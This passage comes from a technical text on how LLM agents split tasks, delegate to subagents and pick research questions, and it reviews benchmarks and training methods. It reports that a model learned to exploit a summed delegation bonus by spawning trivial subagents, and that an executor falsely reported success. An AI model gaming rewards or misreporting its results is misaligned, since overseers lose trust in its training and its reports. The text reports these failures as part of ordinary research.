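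The agent tries a task before splitting it because difficulty is hard to judge in advance. In a simulated household, finding a mug takes one step if the mug is on the countertop and many if it is in the last cabinet the agent checks.

A simple calculation shows when this order saves work. Let *a* be the cost of a direct attempt, *p* its chance of success, and *b* the cost of splitting the task and doing the parts. Splitting immediately costs *b*. Trying first costs *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* on average, which is less than *b* if

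*a* < *p* × *b*

If an attempt takes 20 model calls and splitting takes 60, trying first takes fewer calls on average when the attempt has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding. This assumes that a failed attempt does no damage. That is true in TextCraft, where the agent can always get more logs, but an agent that makes a mistake when ordering stock may already have spent the money.

Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT with GPT-3.5 on TextCraft, household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The table gives the share of tasks each method completed:

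| Method | TextCraft | Household | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct: the basic loop, with written reasoning between actions | 19% | 43.3% | 32% |
| Plan everything first, then carry it out | 27% | 43.3% | 17% |
| ReAct with several attempts | 15% | 47.8% | 30% |
| Reflexion: several attempts, with notes on earlier mistakes | 32% | 57.5% | 35% |
| ADaPT | 52% | 71.6% | 44% |

ADaPT made about as many model calls as the methods that attempt a task several times, so extra computation doesn't explain its lead over them. Those methods restart the whole task even if only one part went wrong, while ADaPT uses its extra calls on the part that failed. But Prasad and colleagues ran each test only once.

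ADaPT also split tasks more when the recipes were deeper. For items with two levels of crafting, its tree of subtasks averaged 1.9 levels, and ADaPT succeeded 78.2% of the time. For items with three levels, the tree averaged 2.8 levels, and ADaPT succeeded 38.7% of the time, compared with 1.8% for ReAct.

### The right size depends on the executor

A strong executor can carry out "find a clean mug" as a single task. A weaker one needs "find a mug" and "clean it" as separate subtasks, and may need a list of places to look.

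In the household tests, when Prasad and colleagues gave the executor examples of only the most basic skills, such as putting down an object, it completed 3.3% of a practice set by itself and 41.7% with ADaPT. A plan written in advance fixes the size of the steps before anybody knows whether the executor can manage them. Such plans helped only an executor that had seen worked examples of each type of task, raising its success rate from 56.7% to 63.4%. The standard executor completed 43.3% of the tasks with or without a plan.

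ADaPT can adjust the size only if the executor detects that it has failed. In TextCraft, the executor usually does, because the item is either in the inventory or not. In the shopping test, a product can match only some of the customer's wishes, and the executor overestimated its success rate by more than 30 percentage points. Whenever it wrongly reported success, ADaPT stopped splitting and left the mistake uncorrected.

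### Returning to the plan above

ADaPT's executor works on a subtask in a separate context that contains little of the plan that produced the subtask. If something unexpected happens, that context may not show why the subtask mattered or what was supposed to come next. *ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps all levels of the tree in one shared context.

In ReCAP, the model writes a full list of subtasks but starts only the first. If that subtask is a single action, the program carries it out. Otherwise, the model splits it further. When the subtask ends, whether it succeeds or fails, the program copies the parent's latest reasoning and remaining subtasks to the end of the context, and the model revises the list before continuing. Without this copying, the original plan would eventually drop out of the context, which usually holds only the last 64 exchanges.

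Zhang and colleagues tested ReCAP with GPT-4o in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen. Some recipes take more than 50 actions, and cutting one vegetable takes three. In the harder version, steps such as cooking take time, so the agent should work on something else while it waits.

| Method | Kitchen without waiting times | Kitchen with waiting times |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38% | 24% |
| ADaPT | 40% | 14% |
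| ReCAP | 70% | 53% |

The ADaPT figures come from Zhang and colleagues' own adaptation, because ADaPT's developers had not tested it in this kitchen. ADaPT did worse than ReAct when there were waiting times, possibly because an executor that is given only one subtask cannot easily switch to another.

In one run, the agent had to cut an onion while a lettuce occupied the cutting board. ReAct put the onion on top of the lettuce, took it off, and kept repeating this. With ReCAP, the model went back to its plan and added a step to move the lettuce to an empty table. As with the three blocks in an earlier section, the solution was a step that wouldn't be part of preparing either ingredient on its own.

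Some recipes also require splitting the task into enough levels to succeed. For a cheeseburger with lettuce and tomato, ReCAP succeeded in 80% of runs with no depth limit, 60% with a limit of four levels, 10% with a limit of three, and 0% with a limit of two.

Making this cheeseburger cost an average of $7.77 per run in model fees. On the much shorter household tasks, ReCAP cost about three times as much as ReAct and raised the success rate from 84% to 91%. On a fact-checking test that needed fewer than ten actions, both methods were 63.5% accurate. Returning to the plan evidently helps most when there is enough work in between for the agent to lose track of it.

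### Fitting the parts to the tools

A subtask can also be the right size and still be impossible because the agent has no tool for it. A shop agent might plan to inspect a supplier's warehouse when it can only send emails. This rarely happens in TextCraft, which has only three commands. AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps, has 457 tools. Descriptions of all of them would take up much of the agent's context, but if it sees only a selection, the tool it needs may be missing.

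*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the agent's tools into a tree. Shopping, for example, has branches for the catalogue, the cart and orders, and each branch contains individual tools. The agent starts at the top and reads short summaries of the branches that seem relevant. Once it knows what kinds of operation are available, it splits the task into stages that match them. It looks up a tool's exact inputs just before using it, and goes back and searches other branches if something is missing.

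Mao and colleagues tested TaReD with GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld's most difficult set of tasks. TaReD completed 69.3%, compared with 51.3% for ReAct, 46.7% for ADaPT and 29.3% for a method that plans everything first. They then kept TaReD's way of splitting and changed only how the agent learned about tools:

| What the agent sees | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| A fixed selection of tools, chosen beforehand | 51.3% |
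| Short descriptions of all 457 tools | 52.0% |
| A selection to which it can add missing tools | 58.7% |
| The tree of tools | 69.3% |

With the fixed selection of tools, TaReD did exactly as well as ReAct, which had the same kind of selection but did not split tasks. So recursive splitting seems to have added little by itself, and the gain came from letting the agent find the right tools and plan around them. Mao and colleagues found strong evidence that a missing tool had blocked 12% of the tasks under a fixed selection, about a quarter of all failures. With the tree, the agent saw information about an average of only about 34 tools per task.

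Searching the tree takes extra model calls and time. TaReD also needs the tools to be sorted sensibly before the agent starts, which is easier for nine known apps than for everything a business might need.

### When one call is enough

All these methods cost more than a direct answer, and many tasks don't need them. Liu and colleagues compared six approaches using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Three of them use a single model call, in which the model may reason step by step or write itself a plan. The others spread the work over several calls. The table shows the best score in each group:

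| Task | One call | Several calls |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 50.1 | 52.1 |
| Short computer programs | 86.2 | 89.9 |
| A story that includes the answers to five trivia questions | 49.6 | 64.3 |
| The same with ten questions | 51.4 | 63.9 |
| Questions that combine several Wikipedia articles | 63.2 | 65.2 |

Using several model calls helped most with the stories. The trivia questions do not depend on each other, so the model can answer them separately before it writes. In a mathematics problem, each step usually depends on the previous one, and a model that works through the steps in one reply already has the problem and the earlier steps in its context.

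Splitting often took many more tokens. For the five-question stories, a sequential plan used about ten times as many tokens as the most token-intensive single-call method. Across all the tasks, a plan with parallel branches used roughly four times as many.

Liu and colleagues therefore built a system in which a model reads each task and picks a method. A checking step then rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system switches to another method, up to three times. About 85% of its final answers came from single-call methods. On the programs and the Wikipedia questions, it came close to the best score while using about a quarter of the average number of tokens.

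On competition mathematics, a larger executor improved the results more than a larger planner did. This fits the household tests, in which the same kind of plan helped one executor but not another.

The choice of method still depends on a model's guess about the task and a model's rating of the answer. ADaPT replaces the first guess with an attempt, but this wastes attempts on deep recipes. If the executor can manage only one crafting step at a time, it fails at every item above the bottom of the recipe tree before ADaPT reaches something it can do. A model that had learned from earlier tasks could skip those failures.

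### Training one model for the whole tree

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to make this choice. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices from its high-scoring attempts more likely.

The agent writes short Python programs, which can call a function that starts a subagent, a copy of the same model with an empty context window. The agent writes each subagent's task and can start several subagents at once or one after another. Subagents can start further subagents, up to a fixed depth. Gandhi and colleagues train the model on its actions at every node of this tree, so it learns both to split tasks and to carry them out. Some other developers train only the orchestrator, as in the parallel research system covered in the next section.

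Every agent in the tree gets a reward. Let *s* be its success at its own task, between 0 and 1, and let *s*₁ to *s*ₙ be the success of the *n* subagents it started directly. Then

*R* = *s* + λ × (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

The second part is a bonus, scaled by λ, for setting subtasks that the subagents can complete. An agent that starts no subagents gets no bonus. With λ = 0.4, an agent earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3 if it succeeds and three of its four subagents do too.

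For the main crafting and web experiments, Gandhi and colleagues set λ to 0 because the untrained model already delegated often enough to solve some tasks. With λ at 0, an agent gains from delegating only if doing so helps with its own task. They used 0.4 for reading long documents, which a later section covers.

Even without the bonus, each subagent earns a reward for its own task, which helps to assign credit. If an agent makes the planks correctly but the beehive fails because of the honeycombs, a reward based on the beehive alone would count the planks as a failure too. On medium-difficulty crafting tasks, separate rewards led to 89% success after 100 training steps, compared with 79% when every subagent received the top agent's reward.

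Training also has to keep the many agents at the bottom of the tree from outweighing the one at the top. Gandhi and colleagues give each level the same total weight. If one agent starts nine subagents, its attempt counts as much as all nine of theirs combined. Without this weighting, success in the same comparison fell from 89% to 75%.

### What the trained model gained

For the crafting tests, Gandhi and colleagues built a harder version of TextCraft with invented items, so the model could not rely on knowing Minecraft. They trained a small, four-billion-parameter model only on medium-difficulty items. For comparison, they trained the same model to work alone. In the test, both models could use up to 256,000 tokens of context, more than any task required.

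| Difficulty | Levels of crafting | Success alone | Success with subagents | Time alone | Time with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2–3 | 97% | 100% | 6.6 s | 8.8 s |
| Medium | 4–6 | 87% | 98% | 38.1 s | 20.9 s |
| Hard | 7–9 | 20% | 88% | 180.0 s | 73.3 s |

The times cover only tasks that both agents solved. On hard items, the agent with subagents took 2.8 times as many steps but finished sooner, because most of its subagents worked at the same time.

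The agents in the tree also had less to reread. A model working alone rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds one page, it has read 31,375 pages after 250 steps (1 + 2 + … + 250), while ten agents that take 25 steps each read 3,250 between them. On the hard tasks that both solved, the single agent processed about 8.6 million tokens and the agents in the tree 1.2 million, although software can store and reuse much of the repeated text.

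More attempts did not make up for the difference. Even with 25 tries at each hard item, the single agent made only 48% of them at least once.

The model also learned to adjust the depth of its tree to the item. During training it could go no deeper than six levels, but in the test it went deeper for the hardest items. Delegation made little difference on easy items. It also made little difference in a search through a user's emails, where one message contained the answer. The model with subagents learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

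Gandhi and colleagues also trained the model on web questions that take several searches. One describes a legend about a mystical woman on a mountain, without naming the legend or the country, and asks when the film of it came out. The agent with subagents answered 20 of 50 such questions correctly, while the agent without them answered 12. On the questions both answered correctly, the agent with subagents took about 18 times as long, 233 seconds instead of 13. Each search depended on the answer to an earlier one, so only 1.6% of the subagents ran in parallel, compared with 83.9% in the crafting game.

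### Needless subtasks

The bonus for successful subagents uses their average success for a reason. Gandhi and colleagues also tried a version that added up the successes without dividing by the number of subagents. With λ = 0.4, the two rules give these rewards:

| What happens | Sum of successes | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The agent and its three subagents all succeed | 2.2 | 1.4 |
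| The agent fails, but ten trivial subtasks succeed | 4.0 | 0.4 |

When the bonus depended on the sum, an agent could earn more by failing the job with ten trivial subtasks than by completing it with three useful ones. The model learned to exploit this by starting more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary tasks, which also slowed each training step. After about 40 steps, its success at the crafting tasks collapsed. When the bonus depended on the average instead, training remained stable for all 50 steps.

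The average removes the reward for additional subtasks, but not for the first one. An agent that could easily succeed alone earns 1.0 for doing so, and 1.4 if it also asks a subagent to do something trivial. Setting λ to 0 removes this incentive, but then the reward doesn't encourage a model that never delegates to try it. The average also doesn't measure whether a subtask was useful. "Make one plank" counts as a complete success even if the recipe needs no planks.

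### What the recipes provide

Crafting suits this kind of training well. Software can check every subtask, while for the web questions another model had to judge whether each subagent had succeeded. The instructions also highly recommended delegating intermediate ingredients, and the agent could look up how many levels of crafting an item needed. The agent therefore had good hints about where to split a task and how much work each part would take. It mainly had to learn when delegating was worthwhile and how to coordinate the results.

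Gandhi and colleagues point out that in most of their experiments the subtasks resembled smaller versions of the parent task. Making planks requires much the same skills as making a beehive, so practice on one helps with the other. Many real tasks split into parts that differ in kind, such as finding information, writing a program and checking that it works. Choosing a supplier, for example, is a different kind of task from making a shop profitable.

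The researchers also trained the model separately for each type of task. They have not yet tested whether a model that learns to delegate in a crafting game would delegate sensibly in other kinds of tasks.

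## Research questions: choosing what to ask next

In a crafting game, the recipes list everything an agent needs, but an agent doing research has to work out which facts it is missing. It has time to look up only a small share of them, so it needs a way to compare questions. Decision theorists compare them by the value of information, which is how much an answer is expected to improve the decision that follows.

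### What a sub-question is worth

Suppose an agent has to choose an action *a*, and the result *U*(*a*) depends on facts it doesn't know. Without asking anything, it can only pick the action with the best expected result. If it asks a question *q* first, it can pick a different action for each answer. The value of the question is the difference:

value(*q*) = E[max over *a* of E(*U*(*a*) | answer)] − max over *a* of E(*U*(*a*))

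E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. A question's value is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer. A question is worth asking if its value exceeds the money and time needed to answer it.

Suppose a product earns $2,000 if there is demand and loses $1,000 if there isn't. The chance of demand is 0.3, so launching it earns 0.3 × 2,000 − 0.7 × 1,000 = −$100 on average. An agent that knows only this should reject the product and earn nothing. If the agent can find out about demand first, it launches the product only in the 30% of cases where there is demand and earns 0.3 × 2,000 + 0.7 × 0 = $600 on average, so the question is worth $600.

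Suppose the agent could instead ask which supplier is cheaper, and the answer would save it $50 if it launched. Launching would still lose $50 on average, so the agent would reject the product whatever the answer, and the question is worth nothing. Once the agent knows there is demand, it will launch, and the same question is worth $50.

The order also affects the cost. If each question costs $20, asking both at once costs $40. An agent that asks about demand first needs the supplier's name only 30% of the time, so it spends $26 on average and makes equally good decisions.

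In practice, answers are often unreliable. If a survey gives the right answer about demand 80% of the time, there is a 24% chance that the agent will launch and find demand, and a 14% chance that it will launch and find none. The survey is worth 0.24 × 2,000 − 0.14 × 1,000 = $340. A survey that is right half the time is worth nothing.

### Why agents can't simply calculate it

To value the question about demand, the agent already needs a probability of demand, and usually nobody can give it one. The values change a great deal with that number:

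| Chance of demand | Average result of launching | Value of asking about demand | Value of asking about suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −$850 | $100 | $0 |
| 0.3 | −$100 | $600 | $0 |
| 0.4 | $200 | $600 | $50 |
| 0.98 | $1,940 | $20 | $50 |

An agent that is 98% sure people want a product will think it more useful to ask about suppliers than to check demand. If its confidence is misplaced, it will compare suppliers for a product that nobody wants.

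The formula also covers only the actions the agent has thought of. If another product is guaranteed to earn $500, the agent can fall back on that, and the value of asking about demand drops from $600 to $450. An agent that hasn't thought of the other product will overvalue the question. It also can't reliably value the question "What else could I sell?", because it would have to guess the possible answers.

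Each answer changes the value of the remaining questions, so the agent has to recalculate after each one. Judging questions one at a time can also mislead it. Suppose answering the supplier question would save $50 and answering a question about shipping would save $60. Neither saving alone covers the expected $100 loss, so each question is worth nothing by itself, but together they are worth $10. Checking every combination is impractical for long lists, since 20 questions form more than a million sets.

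### Anthropic's research system

Developers of research agents mostly rely on rules of thumb instead. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the software behind Claude's Research feature, which works as follows:

1. A lead agent, the orchestrator, thinks about the user's query and saves a plan outside its context window, in case the conversation becomes too long to keep.
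2. It starts several subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each a brief.
3. Each subagent searches in its own context window, adjusts its queries to what it finds, and returns its findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more research. If so, it can start more subagents or change its strategy.
5. Another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

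The lead agent can therefore base later questions on earlier answers, but only between rounds. It waits for every subagent in a group to finish, and it can't redirect a subagent whose question no longer matters.

Early versions of Anthropic's research system started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and kept going when they already had enough results. Anthropic found that agents are bad at judging how much effort a query needs, so it wrote guidelines into the prompt: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and possibly more than ten subagents for complex research. The guidelines are based on the type of query, which is easier to recognise than the value of an answer.

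Another guideline is to start with short, broad searches and narrow them later. Without this guidance, the agents tended to write long, specific queries that returned few results. A broad search may also turn up options the agent had not listed.

### What a brief has to contain

Anthropic at first let the lead agent write short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 chip crisis in the car industry, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The lead agent had picked a reasonable topic but not divided it among the subagents. Anthropic now says each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

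*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of more precise briefs. The system had to identify a 1980s cricket match from several clues and add up its extras (runs not credited to any batter). According to the clues, a player was out in a rare way for which the bowler gets no credit, three players were out without scoring, and three were run out. The team that won the toss also won the match, and its top scorer was named player of the match.

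The main agent used the rare dismissal to narrow the search to five matches. It assigned one match to each of five subagents and told them all to find the scorecard, check each clue, and total the extras. Their reports ruled out four. The main agent checked the remaining scorecard itself and answered 20 + 14 = 34.

These briefs don't overlap, and the shared checklist makes the reports easy to compare. All five subagents totalled the extras, but the total mattered only for the match that fitted the clues. The other four totals were unnecessary, but asking everything at once saved time, and totalling the extras takes little work when a subagent already has the scorecard open.

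The main agent's most valuable step was choosing the five candidates, before it delegated any work. If it had left out the right match, even perfectly written briefs would have led only to rejections.

### What the extra agents add

A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. This is a relative gain (a rise from 40 to 76 points would be about that large), and Anthropic gives no underlying scores.

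In its example, the agents had to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. The single agent searched for one thing after another and failed, while the lead agent succeeded by dividing the work among subagents. But the sub-questions follow almost directly from this query, one for each company. The example is therefore good evidence for parallel searching but weak evidence that the lead agent can find questions nobody has listed.

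The system also uses far more computation. Anthropic reports that single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. We can't credit the 90.2% improvement to better questions without a comparison in which the single agent can use the same number of tokens.

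The company considers the design a poor fit for work in which agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. It counts most coding as such work because coding has fewer tasks that can run in parallel.

### Training the orchestrator

Developers can also train a model to delegate instead of writing guidelines for it. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the company Moonshot, describes an orchestrator that learned through reinforcement learning to split tasks among parallel subagents. Unlike in Recursive Agent Optimization, only the orchestrator learned, and the subagents were fixed, earlier versions of the model. This avoids having to decide which subagents deserve credit, which is hard because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show whether a particular subagent's report was good.

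The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The orchestrator gets a bonus for starting subagents because it can otherwise end up doing everything itself. With that bonus alone, it could start many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully, so the middle part of the reward is for subtasks that the subagents complete. A completed subtask can still be useless, like the unneeded plank in the crafting game. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the final result.

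Moonshot also limited how long a run could take. It measured length in critical steps, which count only the slowest subagent in each group:

critical steps = Σ over stages (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents that take 4, 5 and 12 steps, the stage has 13 critical steps, the orchestrator's one plus the longest subagent's 12, although the agents took 22 steps in total. Dividing the same work into three equal parts of 7 steps reduces the critical steps to 8. Counting critical steps therefore encourages the orchestrator to balance the work. It does little to discourage worthless questions, because adding a fourth subagent that spends 10 steps on a worthless question to the original three would still leave 13 critical steps.

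Moonshot wrote training tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources or analysing long documents. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel.

According to the technical report, the subagents cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent. Kimi says on its website that the subagents shortened total runtime by 80% in internal evaluations. These figures measure speed, not how well the system chose what to search for. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) treats the company's published claims about its system as not independently reproduced.

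### Rewarding only the right answer

Wu and colleagues train one model to act as both the main agent and the subagents. A run earns a reward only if its final answer is correct, with no bonus for delegating or finishing quickly. Training compares four attempts at each question, encouraging the choices made in above-average attempts and discouraging those made in below-average ones.

The main agent's choices always follow this rule. For the subagents, Wu and colleagues add a filter. Another model, which knows the correct answer, reads each subagent's brief, report and evidence, and labels the report as helpful, neutral or harmful. Ruling out a plausible candidate with good evidence counts as helpful, while guessing the right answer without evidence counts as neutral. The labels affect training as follows:

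| Label | The attempt was better than average | The attempt was worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Encourage the subagent's choices | Leave them alone |
| Neutral | Encourage them | Discourage them |
| Harmful | Leave them alone | Discourage them |

A subagent that correctly ruled out a cricket match would therefore not be penalised if the main agent then added up the extras wrongly.

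Wu and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones on BrowseComp. All three started from the same model, which had already learned to imitate examples through supervised training.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Main agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
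| Both roles, same credit for all | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Both roles, filtered credit | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Training only the main agent, as Moonshot did, made the model slightly worse. The model, data and reward were different from Kimi's, so this isn't a test of Kimi. With filtered credit, accuracy rose by one percentage point and critical steps fell by about 40%, even though speed earned no reward. Wu and colleagues suspect that more reliable reports leave the main agent with fewer errors to fix, but they didn't measure this directly.

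Most of the improvement in accuracy came before reinforcement learning. The original model, Ling-3-Flash, scored 58.0% with subagents and 59.0% without them, so delegating didn't help. Supervised training raised the score with subagents to 72.5%, and reinforcement learning added the last point. The finished model scored 66.5% without subagents, so it had learned to benefit from delegating.

Training does not solve the problem of when an agent should stop asking questions. In theory, the agent should stop when no remaining question is worth the resources needed to answer it. Among 84 works on multi-agent systems and related topics, up to May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trains this decision. In Wu and colleagues' longest training run, the number of critical steps began to rise faster after about 50 updates, with no lasting gain in correct answers.

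### How well models orchestrate

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The tasks included finding facts online to fill in a table, working out why a computer system failed, and writing a long survey from several papers. The orchestrator had to start subagents, choose a model for each from a pool of six weaker models, and combine their results. It could not use tools or solve the task itself.

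GPT-5.4 had the highest average score as an orchestrator, 50.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. The lowest-scoring orchestrator averaged 25.2, slightly better than any of its helpers. Those six weaker models scored between 17.9 and 24.4 when they worked alone.

Kimi K2.5 came ninth of the ten, with a score of 32.8, even though Moonshot had trained it as an orchestrator. It ran more subagents at once than any other model but did not save the most time, so starting many subagents evidently does not ensure that they get useful work. Its low score may partly reflect the unfamiliar setup, since Moonshot had trained it in a system where the orchestrator could also use tools.

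No model scored above 10 on diagnosing system failures. In this task, the agent has to search logs and measurements for an unknown cause, and one finding often determines where to look next. GPT-5.4 scored much higher, 87.8, on downloading a specified set of files, where the request mostly determines the subtasks.

Gao and colleagues also tested a single agent with the same budget as a team. On long surveys, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.2 alone, 31.3 when it kept revising until it had spent the team's average budget, and 40.5 when it led a team. The team also did better at reading many documents and searching the web, but not at diagnosing failures. This is more direct evidence for dividing the work than Anthropic's comparison. But the team could also use five other models, so the gain may not come from the division alone.

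Advice from earlier runs helped in some cases. Gao and colleagues had a model summarise what had worked in GPT-5.4's runs and gave the summary to the orchestrator, which raised GPT-5.4's score for diagnosing failures from 10.0 to 16.4. Haiku's web-search score rose from 19.1 to 23.6 with lessons from other web searches, but fell from 19.1 to 11.4 with lessons from reading documents. Lessons about dividing one kind of research apparently don't transfer well to another.

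### Scoring the sub-questions themselves

Gao and colleagues had a language model rate how well each orchestrator split the task, from 0 to 100, regardless of whether the final answer was right. They did this because an orchestrator can ask good questions and still get bad answers, so a final score can't show whether the questions were good. A high rating requires a small set of meaningful subproblems that fit the task, don't repeat each other, and take account of which subproblems depend on others. A plan to "analyze everything" gets a low rating.

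A person also scored 50 runs of each task to check these ratings. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.79 for splitting the task, 0.77 for delegating and 0.73 for combining results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 had the highest ratings overall. Models generally got their lowest ratings for combining results, so on this measure they are better at delegating questions than at using the answers.

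The ratings measure whether a plan looks sensible, which is not quite the same as how valuable its questions are. A plan to ask about both demand and suppliers would probably get a good rating, even though the supplier question is worthless until the agent knows about demand. The judge would have to work through the probabilities and payoffs to see that.

Wu and colleagues' labels come closer, because their judge knows the correct answer and can tell whether a report moved the research towards it. Even after training, only 31.5% of the reports were helpful, and about 59% were neutral. The neutral reports include duplicated work and reports too general to be useful, but also careful searches that found nothing, so a report may be labelled neutral because the question was bad or because the search was unlucky.

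A direct test would be to run the same research with and without one answer and compare the results. This takes many extra runs for every question. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only one explicitly estimates the contribution of individual messages between agents by comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

### Choosing which line of work to continue

*SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) also isolates the choice of what to do next, by giving the orchestrator no other job. It uses problems such as packing circles and scheduling database transactions, where software can score every attempt but nobody knows the best possible solution. Agents that work on such problems for hours tend to settle on one approach early and then make small improvements to it.

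In the test, each subagent made one attempt to improve an existing program. The orchestrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could only choose which program the subagent would start from. It couldn't suggest ideas or write a brief. Virk and colleagues compared it with fixed schedules, in which a set number of agents worked side by side for a set number of rounds and could build on each other's results. Both methods had 60 attempts. The table gives the best of five schedules for each problem, with scores averaged over three runs:

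| Problem | Best schedule (agents × rounds) | Score with the schedule | Score with the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing (higher is better) | 15 × 4 | 0.6369 | 0.6787 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 20 × 3 | 2.244 | 2.294 |
| Transaction scheduling (higher is better) | 20 × 3 | 3,775 | 4,049 |
| Cloudcast (lower is better) | 10 × 6 | 714.3 | 672.3 |
| Third autocorrelation (lower is better) | 5 × 12 | 1.4649 | 1.4652 |

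The orchestrator did better on four of the five problems and slightly worse on the other. A schedule gives every round the same number of agents, while the orchestrator could try many approaches at first and then concentrate on the promising ones. Its choices added only 7.7% to the tokens the agents wrote. The orchestrator did need to be a capable model, though. MiniMax-M2.5, the cheaper model used for the subagents, performed poorly in that role.

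The orchestrator also had an advantage few research agents have, because every program came with a score. The scores measured how good each line of work was so far, but not how much it could still improve.

The line of work with the best results so far may not be the one most worth continuing. In a longer run, the full version of the system tried to make a language model generate text faster. After a lot of work on other approaches, the 23rd subagent to finish started again from the original program and tried processing several requests together. This became the most effective part of the final solution, which was 4.58 times as fast as ordinary generation, compared with 1.80 times for a single long-running agent, though accuracy on test questions fell from 65.8% to 60.6%. The system had found a neglected option, since processing requests together is already a well-known technique.

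In this full version, the orchestrator can also write prompts for the subagents. Virk and colleagues had to tell it not to prescribe specific ideas, because otherwise it got stuck on a narrow range of them and kept the subagents within that range too. They wanted it to identify what was limiting the current solutions and give different subagents different problems to solve. Even with detailed instructions, it struggled to do this.

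## Software projects divided among many agents

Subagents that search the web can mostly ignore each other, because a wrong answer from one doesn't damage what the rest have found. Agents that write a program together have to coordinate more, because if one renames a function, code that another wrote may stop working. How well agents can build software together therefore depends on how the program divides into parts, a problem human teams faced decades before agents existed.

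### Strong links inside, weak links between

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the elements within each part affect each other strongly, while the parts affect each other only weakly. His example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by flimsy partitions. If some cubicles start out warmer than others, the temperature evens out within each room in a few hours but takes days to even out across the building. Someone predicting the temperatures in one room over the next hour can ignore the other rooms. Over several days the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

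A program suits a large team of agents if its parts are mostly independent. The agents working on one part can then ignore the rest most of the time, and a short summary is enough when they can't. Otherwise, every agent has to keep up with every other. *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents form 45 pairs and 80 form 3,160.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, which the agents share equally, and each agent also spends 15 minutes keeping up with each of the others. The project then takes

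100/*n* + 0.25 × (*n* − 1) hours

Ten agents finish the program in 12.25 hours and twenty finish in 9.75, but eighty take 21 hours. If the eighty are split into eight groups of ten, and one leader per group keeps track of the other seven leaders, even the leaders, who have the most to do, finish in 5.25 hours. This only works if the program divides into eight weakly linked parts.

### Hiding the decisions that may change

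The computer scientist David Parnas argued in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) that programmers tended to draw the boundaries between modules in the wrong place. His example is a small indexing program that takes lines of text, such as book titles, and produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "Planning for robots" also appears as "for robots Planning" and "robots Planning for". The program lists all the rotations alphabetically, so a reader can find a title under any of its words.

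The obvious division follows the order of the work. One module reads the lines, another rotates them, a third sorts and a fourth prints. But all four handle the stored text directly, so they depend on how the program stores it. If the text no longer fits in the computer's memory and has to go on a disk, the programmers must change every module.

Parnas instead gave each module a decision to hide from the others. One module stores the lines, and the rest can reach the text only through its functions, for example by requesting the third character of the second word in line 5. If the storage changes, only this module has to change. Similarly, the rotation module hides whether it saves the rotations or computes them on request.

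He recommended listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then building a module around each. Both of his divisions are complete, and he noted that the two finished programs could be identical when they run, but the divisions differ in how much each programmer has to know about the others' work. Dividing the first section's shop into buying and selling has the same drawback as dividing the indexing program by stages. The weakness of his rule is that somebody has to guess correctly which decisions will change.

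### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

Some software work hardly needs a clever division. An agent that misses a security flaw in one file doesn't spoil the search in another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which 45 agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. They all got the same instructions and could talk on a shared forum, where they reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that worked alone, each on an assigned section of the code. The results for Claude Mythos Preview were:

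| | Coordinating agents | Agents with assigned places |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |

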